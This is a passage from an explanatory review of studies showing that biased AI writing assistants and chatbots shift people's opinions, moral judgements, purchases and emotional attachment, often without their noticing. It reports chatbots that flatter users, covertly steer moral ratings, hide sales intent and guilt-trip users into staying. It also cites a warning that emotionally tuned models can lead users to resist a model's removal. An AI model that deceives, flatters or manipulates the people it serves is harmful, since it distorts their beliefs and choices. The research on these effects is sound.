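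In the first experiment, about 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions still shifted. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true in this experiment, the people who accepted nothing probably started out further from the assistant's position than average, which makes their shift more surprising.

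### What participants said about the assistant

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with the statements "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced" and "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument".

Independent raters judged a sample of the assistant's suggestions and found that 86% of the complete sentences supported the side the researchers had chosen. Yet only 10% of the participants who shared the assistant's view, and 30% of those who held the opposite view, said that its suggestions were unbalanced. About 34% of the first group and 20% of the second agreed that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

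Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked about the same two things and got similar answers. About three-quarters of the people with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News. Dolan reports that most participants completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

Both statements are awkwardly worded. Someone who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible might have agreed that they were "reasonable and balanced", so the answers may overstate how many people missed the bias. Someone who got an idea for one sentence could truthfully say that the assistant had "inspired" their argument, even if their opinion of social media hadn't changed. Some people who acknowledged an influence may therefore not have recognised any change in their beliefs.

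The split between participants who shared the assistant's view and those who opposed it is also unreliable. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because asking earlier might have made them feel bound to stick to their answers. Anyone the assistant had persuaded may have misremembered agreeing with it all along and been put in the wrong group.

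### Were the people who denied it wrong?

A shift of half a point is an average, so many of the people who said the assistant had not influenced them may have been right. Suppose 100 people use it, their answers move by half a point on average, and 70 of them deny any influence. The average would be the same whether 50 people moved by one point each or 25 moved by two points and the rest didn't move. If only 25 moved, they could all be among the 30 who didn't deny being influenced, and every denial would be true.

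It is possible but unlikely that those 30 people account for the whole shift. They would have had to move by about 1.7 points each on a scale that spans only four points, which is a lot for one short essay. Some of the 70 had therefore probably moved without realising it, though we can't identify them from the average.

Even with a record of each person's opinion beforehand, researchers cannot tell whether the assistant changed a particular person's mind. A man who answered 3 in the first survey and 4 after writing may have read a news story in between, or he may give slightly different answers on different days. In the group that wrote alone, such changes cancelled out on average, but individuals may still have changed their answers. Researchers could check whether the people who denied being influenced had, as a group, moved towards the AI's position, but this would not identify which of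 them the assistant had influenced. Similarly, an experiment on family quarrels might show that sycophantic chatbots turn people against their relatives, but not whether a chatbot had turned the woman in the earlier example against her brother.

Participants may also have noticed the influence and denied it because they wanted to seem independent. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. Some agents may have believed this, and others may have been protecting their reputations.

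People answering an online survey about a writing tool have less reputation to protect, though they might not want to admit that the tool influenced their thinking. But pride can't easily explain why so many called the suggestions balanced, because they could have looked discerning by pointing out the bias while still denying that it affected them. Their answers about balance are therefore stronger evidence of a failure to notice than their denials of influence.

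Nobody knows how long the shift lasts. Both teams measured opinions soon after the writing task, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in their study was probably temporary. If it wears off by the next morning, failing to notice it may not matter much to the writer, although other people may still read what they wrote. Using the same assistant every day might renew the shift each time or increase it. Researchers would have to ask the same people again weeks or months later to find out.

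### Borrowed arguments and forgotten opinions

People may miss the influence partly because they take the assistant's ideas for their own. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, and replayed each session on screen while they talked. One participant said the assistant had not influenced them, because they had chosen not to use some of its suggestions. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". The participants felt in control because they could reject any sentence, but they did not choose which sentences the assistant offered. As Requarth argues, spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that you have started to think about a different question.

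Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, their odds of writing about it were about four times as high, and their odds of writing about it in words they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. Part of this may be because the assistant continued what people had already begun, so someone who mentioned addiction would have got more suggestions about it. But people randomly assigned the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction and bullying than those who wrote alone.

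A biased assistant can also influence people by provoking them. Two interviewees said that suggestions they disagreed with made them want to argue back. If some participants in the larger experiments moved away from the assistant's position for this reason, they would have offset some of those who moved towards it, and the average shift would understate how many people the assistant affected.

People will also endorse AI text that sounds more extreme than what they wrote themselves. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. They then received an AI-written version of each, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph, and in about half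 of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Readers who didn't know how the paragraphs had been written judged the opinions in the AI versions to be more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100. Most writers said they would not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. No one had told these models to take a side. However, the readers' ratings measure how the writers came across, which may differ from what the writers went on to believe.

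People later lose track of which ideas were their own and which came from the AI. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, the researchers asked them where each idea had come from. When the idea came from the chatbot and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than when the participant had done both. If people were right 90% of the time about work entirely their own (odds of 9 to 1), cutting those odds by 95% would leave them right only 31% of the time. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

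The other possible reason is that people forget what they used to think, as Wolfe and Williams found with beliefs about spanking. The 2023 experiment offers some evidence of this. It assigned the assistants at random, so the groups should have started with the same opinions on average. But when Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task, the answers leaned towards the view their assistant favoured, by 14% of a standard deviation. This is less than the shift in their current opinions, so they may have noticed part of the change. Some may also have adjusted their answers to seem consistent.

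Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment showed that people's opinions shifted, but not which of these two explanations accounts for their failure to notice. Both could be true of the same person. To test them separately, researchers could show participants their essays a week later and ask which ideas had come from the assistant and what they had answered in the first survey. Someone who remembered their old answer but claimed the assistant's arguments as their own would fit the first explanation, and someone who recognized the assistant's arguments but misremembered their old answer would fit the second.

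It is also unclear why the opinions changed. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or worked out what they thought from it. The assistant's arguments may also have come to mind more easily afterwards.

Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. This gives him a record of his earlier opinion and of which ideas were his.

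### Why warnings may not help

Since most people in the first experiment had not noticed the bias, Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that pointing it out would protect users. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others about it right after they finished writing. Neither approach significantly reduced the shift.

Accounts of the warning differ. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Naaman says the researchers told people that the AI was going to be biased, or had been. But the magazine describes a warning about misinformation, and Science News compares the warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The wording matters because someone looking for mistakes will check facts, which won't reveal the bias in an essay that is accurate but one-sided.

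Even after a clear warning about bias, it is hard for people to correct for the assistant's influence. They would need to know how much it had changed their views, which they can't work out if they have forgotten what they thought before. They may also accept that the assistant was biased and still feel that the essay says what they believe.

Röttger and colleagues also tested warnings, with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a notice saying, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They were just as likely to prefer the AI's paragraphs as writers who saw no notice, and edited them no more often. The researchers conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people prefer the AI's version. But a writer can believe that AI tends to exaggerate and still not notice exaggeration in a particular paragraph, just as people accept that others are biased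 but don't think they are biased themselves.

A different warning did reduce a chatbot's influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference.

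The warning may protect people somewhat more than measured, because it can't prevent changes that would have happened without the chatbot. The chatbot nearly always argued against the person's first answer, and people who give a strong answer once often give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between.

Autocomplete may be harder to guard against than a chatbot's arguments in a conversation, because it finishes the user's sentences and its words are not clearly separate from the user's own. In a conversation they are separate, so a user who has read a warning knows what to distrust.

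But the two results may also be less different than they look. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, which had 1,216 participants, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points out of 100, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had only 1,097 participants, so they could have missed a moderate benefit from the warning. A larger experiment that gave the same warning to users of both kinds of tool would help settle this. Williams-Ceci also wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each biased suggestion, while the person decides whether to accept it.

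## Flattering and persuasive chatbots in experiments

In experiments on conversation rather than autocomplete, some people notice when a chatbot is trying to sell them something or begging them to stay, but people seem less likely to notice when it simply agrees with them.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects people who have fallen out with someone. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

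Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the poster in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as justified for some participants and unjustified for the others. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

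In the live conversations, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than people with the critical one, and 0.49 points less willing to make repairs. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being right and 1 to 1.5 points for repair. In their messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

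These figures compare flattery with criticism, so they don't show the effect of flattery alone. If people would rate themselves 5 without advice, a one-point gap could mean that the flattering chatbot raised their rating to 6 and the critical one had no effect, or that the critical chatbot lowered it to 4 and the flattering one had no effect. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral chatbot, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

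In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions about such things as investing money, sharing it and supporting public policies. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided alone. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who decided alone. A version instructed to flatter more had a weaker moderating effect, but it did not push people further apart than deciding alone did. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% thought the chatbot would drive people apart.

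Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a flattering chatbot mentions enough facts and counterarguments to outweigh the flattery. This may be less true of a family quarrel, because the chatbot has only one side's account. The woman who fell out with her brother could leave out everything he had done for their mother, and the chatbot could not bring it up. Still, given Conlon and Schwardmann's result, we can't safely assume that flattering advice leaves people more one-sided than they would have been without it.

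### Why agreement does not feel like influence

Participants in the live conversations rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality than the critical one's. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. The appendix to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper with the same title, reports that comments about objectivity appeared in 7% of participants' written reflections on the flattering replies and 8% of those on the critical ones. Judging by these figures, the later paper overstates the case when it says participants "frequently" described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". More people may have thought the chatbot objective without saying so, since nobody had asked them about it yet. But participants evidently did not become much more suspicious of bias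 when the chatbot sided with them.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers asked participants how objective the adviser seemed. Flattery had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser more objective.

None of this shows that participants failed to notice an influence, because the researchers did not ask whether the chatbot had changed their minds. Many would probably have said no. Someone who meets an objection has to deal with it, and may remember doing so. When a chatbot agrees with someone, they keep the same position but become surer of it, which can feel like having been right all along. The reply also seems accurate because it matches what they already believe.

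The chatbot may also influence people through what it leaves out. In the live conversations, the flattering chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the critical chatbot did. The woman in the example could read dozens of replies about her brother without noticing that the chatbot had never asked how he saw the argument.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to fix faulty models with the help of two chatbots, then interviewed them about whether they had noticed sycophancy. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions, while the other politely corrected them. With the flattering chatbot, students relied more often on bad advice and did significantly worse at the task. But they rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability,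 and 71% said they had noticed no difference between them. The study was small, and its participants were beginners, who would have found it hard to spot bad advice. However, they had used both chatbots, so they had a comparison that most users lack.

Sycophancy may be easier to see when someone else is receiving it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". When chatbots had been instructed either to flatter or to challenge the user, readers rated the flattering ones as more sycophantic. These readers had no stake in the conversation and had a list of things to look for. Rehani and colleagues did not test whether the users would have given the same ratings.

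The readers disliked some parts of sycophancy more than others. They tended to think badly of chatbots that seemed too eager to please and well of enthusiastic ones, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more flattering version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may therefore dislike gushing praise but not quiet agreement.

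### Moral judgements after five minutes of conversation

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that tried to change people's minds. The 53 participants, mostly students in Hong Kong, rated eight situations from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly, and in another, a teacher hits a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the situation again.

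Half of these conversations were about the situation. The chatbot was instructed to lower the participant's rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5. It was to do this subtly, by asking questions and offering comparisons, without ever revealing which way it was steering. In the other conversations, a chatbot discussed neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated the situations again.

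| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot steered towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot steered towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages cover the 26 people who had all three kinds of conversation and returned for the follow-up. Among all 47 who returned, ratings in the leniency conversations fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

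The chatbot always steered people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by looking separately at high and low ratings in the neutral conversations. Neither changed significantly over the five minutes, so drift probably doesn't explain the immediate shift. But discussing the situation might have softened people's views even if the chatbot hadn't steered them, and the neutral conversations, which were about pets, don't control for that.

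The two-week result is weaker. By then, high ratings from the neutral conversations had also fallen significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues treat this as evidence that the influence lasted. But if only the neutral ratings fell, the gap between the two must have narrowed, so part of the difference at two weeks was probably ordinary drift. They also say the effect strengthened over time, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

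### Were the participants unaware?

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not know the chatbot was trying to influence them, but do not report asking participants whether they had noticed. Instead, participants rated how much they liked each chatbot and how convincing they found it, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the persuasive and neutral chatbots.

People can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is trying to persuade them, just as jurors can find a lawyer pleasant and convincing and still know which side the lawyer is on. It is also unclear what "convincing" meant to people who had just been chatting about cats.

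People's opinion of a source can be a poor guide to how much it has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on AI-written summaries, participants were often swayed by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. Similar ratings for two chatbots are therefore weak evidence of whether people noticed being influenced.

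The ratings may not have been similar, since a sample of 53 can give a non-significant result even when there is a real difference. The published test result for liking (t = 1.586) is compatible with almost no difference, but also with a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. To show that two sets of ratings are practically the same, researchers need to decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

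Participants also rated the same situation twice within a few minutes, so many probably remembered their first number. Someone who moved from 3 to 5 could have noticed the change and easily attributed it to the conversation. They may have thought the discussion had helped them think more carefully. It is more plausible that they missed the chatbot's hidden aim, because it was instructed to appear neutral. Teng and colleagues could have tested this by asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to move their judgement, and in which direction.

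### Shoppers who noticed a sales pitch

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, invited 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored but did not tell most of the participants.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For some of these people, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For others, it was instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book, and in some cases also to hide that intent. Afterwards, the researchers asked all participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which books it favoured.

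| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Share of the books they named that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | about 12% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | about 10% | 37.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

The last column covers only people who reported bias, and its two approximate figures were calculated from the other published results. Since one book in five was sponsored, someone guessing at random would be correct about 20% of the time. People who reported bias in the persuasive chatbot were correct far more often, so most of them had really seen what it was doing. On the search page, people who reported bias did little better than chance.

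Most people did not notice the chatbot's bias, but many of them had no influence to report because it had not changed their choice. About 27 in 100 people picked a sponsored book when the chatbot only listed those books first, and 61 did when it tried to persuade them. Persuasion therefore changed the choice of at least 34 people in 100. Only 22 in 100 noticed any bias. Even if all 22 were among the 34, at least 12 people in 100 were persuaded to choose a different book without noticing the bias.

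The same calculation gives no such minimum for the chatbot that hid its intent. It changed the choices of about 14 people in 100, and about 15 in 100 noticed bias, so everyone it influenced could have noticed. That seems unlikely, since about 10 in 100 reported bias even when the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone, but these averages can't rule it out.

Hiding its intent also made the chatbot less effective. The openly persuasive chatbot highly praised nearly every sponsored book and wrote on average 67 more words about each than about the others. The chatbot hiding its intent praised sponsored books less strongly and sold about a third fewer of them. Warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them were the techniques most closely associated with shoppers choosing a sponsored book. To detect this influence, shoppers would have had to notice what was missing, as would people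 using the flattering chatbot that ignored the other side of a quarrel.

The experiment involved a single session and a cheap product, so people may have had little reason to be wary. They might watch more closely for a sales pitch when choosing a pension.

### What gives influence away

No experiment has directly compared an evident motive, pressure and disagreement, so we have to compare separate studies, which measured noticing in different ways.

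People find a chatbot more manipulative, and are persuaded less, when they are shown its motive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated. Others saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. People who saw the instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than people who saw only the label. The opinions of those who saw the instructions moved by 6.3 points out of 100, compared with 12.6 points among people who saw neither.

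The AI label alone had almost no effect, and the sample here was large enough to rule out a change of more than 0.4 points in how manipulative the conversation seemed. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label. Everyone had also heard that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. Knowing its general motive was therefore not enough to stop people being persuaded, which may help explain why vaguer warnings about writing assistants failed.

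People can also notice when a chatbot pressures them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user on popular companion apps and end its conversations with a farewell, 1,200 in all. In 37% of cases, the companion tried to delay the departure, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something interesting to come. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, people recognised these replies as more manipulative than ordinary ones, and objected most to needy or coercive language. The pressure is easy to spot during a goodbye because the user has just said they want to leave and the chatbot is openly resisting.

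People notice a chatbot's stance more when it disagrees with them, but they don't necessarily notice an attempt to persuade them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or stayed neutral. Trust differed between the three, and people who talked to the opposing chatbot complained that it was rigid and inconsistent. But *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research finding that people see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and so resist opposing views from chatbots less.

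The woman's chatbot gives her few of these clues. It has nothing obvious to gain from her quarrel, it doesn't plead with her to stay, and it almost never contradicts her.

Even people who notice an influence may not resist it. The goodbye messages that people found manipulative still kept them talking, out of curiosity or anger. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, most people who had chosen their book over a dollar in cash still kept it. Much cruder flattery had a similar effect in a 1997 experiment that Requarth describes, in which B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. They repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with their performance. Those players still felt better about themselves and rated their performance higher than players who received neutral feedback.

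## Emotional dependence on chatbots and what users say about it

Emotional dependence here means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that the person finds hard to reduce or that displaces other support. People can say that they depend on a chatbot and still go on depending on it, whereas people who sincerely call their own belief a delusion have begun to let go of it. In the reports that the Human Line Project collected, users mentioned compulsive use more often than onlookers did.

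Teenagers on Reddit describe deleting the Character.AI app and reinstalling it when they feel low, according to *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025). One wrote, "I know I should stop, but I just can't". In 36 of the posts (11%), teenagers asked for advice on how to quit. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) mentions a user who had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with one chatbot and acknowledged being attached to it. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told an AI companion how sad it felt to be venting to an AI for lack of anyone else.

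Other users are attached and see nothing wrong. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Emotional dependence or addiction came up in 9.5% of them, while 71.0% mentioned no harm. The second figure is hard to interpret because those posters may have been unharmed, unaware of any harm or writing about something else.

### Questionnaires and usage logs

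In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies that compared users' answers with records of their use. The first, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial in which 981 American adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

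Participants filled in questionnaires every week. One measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, covering distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. It was adapted from a scale about dependence on people. Another covered problematic use, such as preoccupation and loss of control. The researchers estimated time spent from the message logs. They counted the actual gap between messages if the next one came within a minute, and 15 seconds otherwise, so two minutes spent composing a message counted as 15 seconds. A check against voice recordings showed that this method tended to underestimate the time.

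Heavier users were more dependent on both measures. Each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with a dependence score about 0.10 points higher at the end, and heavier users were lonelier and saw other people less. The difference in dependence was small, and most participants were not very dependent, with an average score of 1.45 after the first week. The researchers did not control how long people used ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

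Dependence on a chatbot is hard to measure before someone has used it, so Fang and colleagues first measured it at the end of week one. Any attachment that formed during that week became part of the baseline. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and more than 1,500 of the 2,539 people who enrolled did not complete it.

Which chatbot seemed riskier to a company would have depended on whether it tracked minutes of use or dependence scores adjusted for use. People with the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for text. But at equal amounts of use, they scored 0.11 points lower for dependence than people who typed. Minutes of speech and minutes of typing may not be comparable, however, especially when a formula has estimated them.

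Dependence also came from impersonal conversation. Among people who used ChatGPT for longer, those assigned impersonal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own. Reddit users describe something similar. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) sorts their accounts into escapist role-play, companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". People in the last group may not think of their use as emotional.

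The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary use of ChatGPT. It compared some of the heaviest users of voice mode with randomly chosen voice mode users. A pop-up survey drew 4,076 replies. Software labelled conversations for emotional signs, such as seeking support or expressing affection, so that no researcher had to read them.

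The two groups answered the survey similarly. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly less likely to report enjoying casual conversations with it. Yet heavy users' conversations showed more emotional signs on every measure. Heavy users may play down their attachment or fail to see it, but part of the gap has a more ordinary explanation. The signs that Phang and colleagues single out as more than twice as common among heavy users were things ChatGPT did, such as using pet names and making demands. A user whom ChatGPT calls "honey" can truthfully say that he doesn't consider it a friend. The people who chose to answer the survey may also have differed from the rest of their group.

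A fairer test compared survey answers with labelled conversations for about 400 heavy users. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection and sought more support when using it. Users' descriptions of the relationship therefore matched how they talked to it, at least roughly.

It is less clear whether users knew that the relationship was changing. Over the following weeks, emotional signs held steady or declined for most heavy users but increased for a small group. The survey had only one question about change, which was whether ChatGPT had affected how much the person wanted to be with other people. OpenAI also began following people only once they were among the heaviest users, when much of the change might already have happened.

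### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

The strongest later evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They had altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned the version and the subject of conversation, which was either personal and emotional matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

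At first, the warm versions were more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to four. Participants' sadness when conversations ended increased over the month with every version, and was on average six points higher with the warm ones. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. Four weeks with a warm chatbot did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health compared with a cold one.

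Kirk and colleagues also found that in 23.0% of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot rose while liking for it fell, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependence forming. This figure means little on its own, because sadness rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so we would expect both in about 28% if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. When the warm chatbot also discussed emotional matters instead of politics, it was one more for every 11.

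Participants gave all the ratings themselves, one session or one week at a time, so someone could answer honestly every week and never realise that they were enjoying the chatbot less and missing it more. The researchers could see the trend because they had kept the earlier answers. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, which suggests that people may not know how attached they are until they face losing the chatbot. People answering a survey question such as OpenAI's "I will feel upset if I lose access to ChatGPT" have to predict how they will feel.

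*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* found no effect in a smaller experiment. Its 52 participants rated their dependence on chatbots at 2.66 after a period of friendly conversations with AI and 2.61 after a period of keeping a journal. This makes a large, rapid effect on most people unlikely, but a study of this size could easily miss an effect that occurs in one person in 23.

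Four weeks is also a short time in which to study a relationship. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. In the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. These links were weak, and because the researchers measured all three at the same time, people may have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends. Also, 63% of the original group did not answer the second survey, and heavy users who felt fine may have been more or less willing than others to answer it.

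### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and the protests peaked.

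The protesters were open about their attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional bond and 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes. Some users had named their chatbot and did not accept GPT-5 as the same companion. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", one wrote. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag up to the end of March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% mentioned users' rights.

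Outsiders often saw users' attachment as a symptom. OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, and a member of its technical staff wrote on X that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern.

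The users who protested the removal of GPT-4o had a serious answer to the claim that their objections showed unhealthy attachment. People grieve for friends, pets and even favourite cafés, and others don't usually take the grief as proof that they should never have cared. Someone who is ill or isolated may have found that GPT-4o calmed them when nobody else was available, and they know better than a researcher whether it did. Many users also had practical reasons to object, because they had arranged their work around the model or paid for a choice of models, and lost it without warning. And if objecting to the removal is itself a sign of unhealthy attachment, anything a contented user says in the model's defence will count against them.

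Some researchers share part of this view. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, says that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that people can have intense romantic feelings for a chatbot and still have a clear sense of what is real, and warns against shaming them.

The protesters are right that distress at a loss doesn't show that the attachment was harmful, and they can reliably report how much comfort they felt. They are less able to judge what GPT-4o did for them in the long run. One user wrote that it had saved them from anxiety and depression. This is a claim about cause, like a wife's claim that ChatGPT ruined her marriage, and experience alone can't settle it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit on average, but it tested a different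 model for four weeks on a cross-section of British adults. Its results don't rule out a lasting benefit for someone who was housebound and talked to GPT-4o for a year.

To judge whether someone's attachment is harmful, it would help to know whether they have tried and failed to cut down, and whether they see other people less than before. The posts rarely make either clear. They also came from only 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each, so they may not represent the many other people who used GPT-4o.

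### Why gradual change is hard to report

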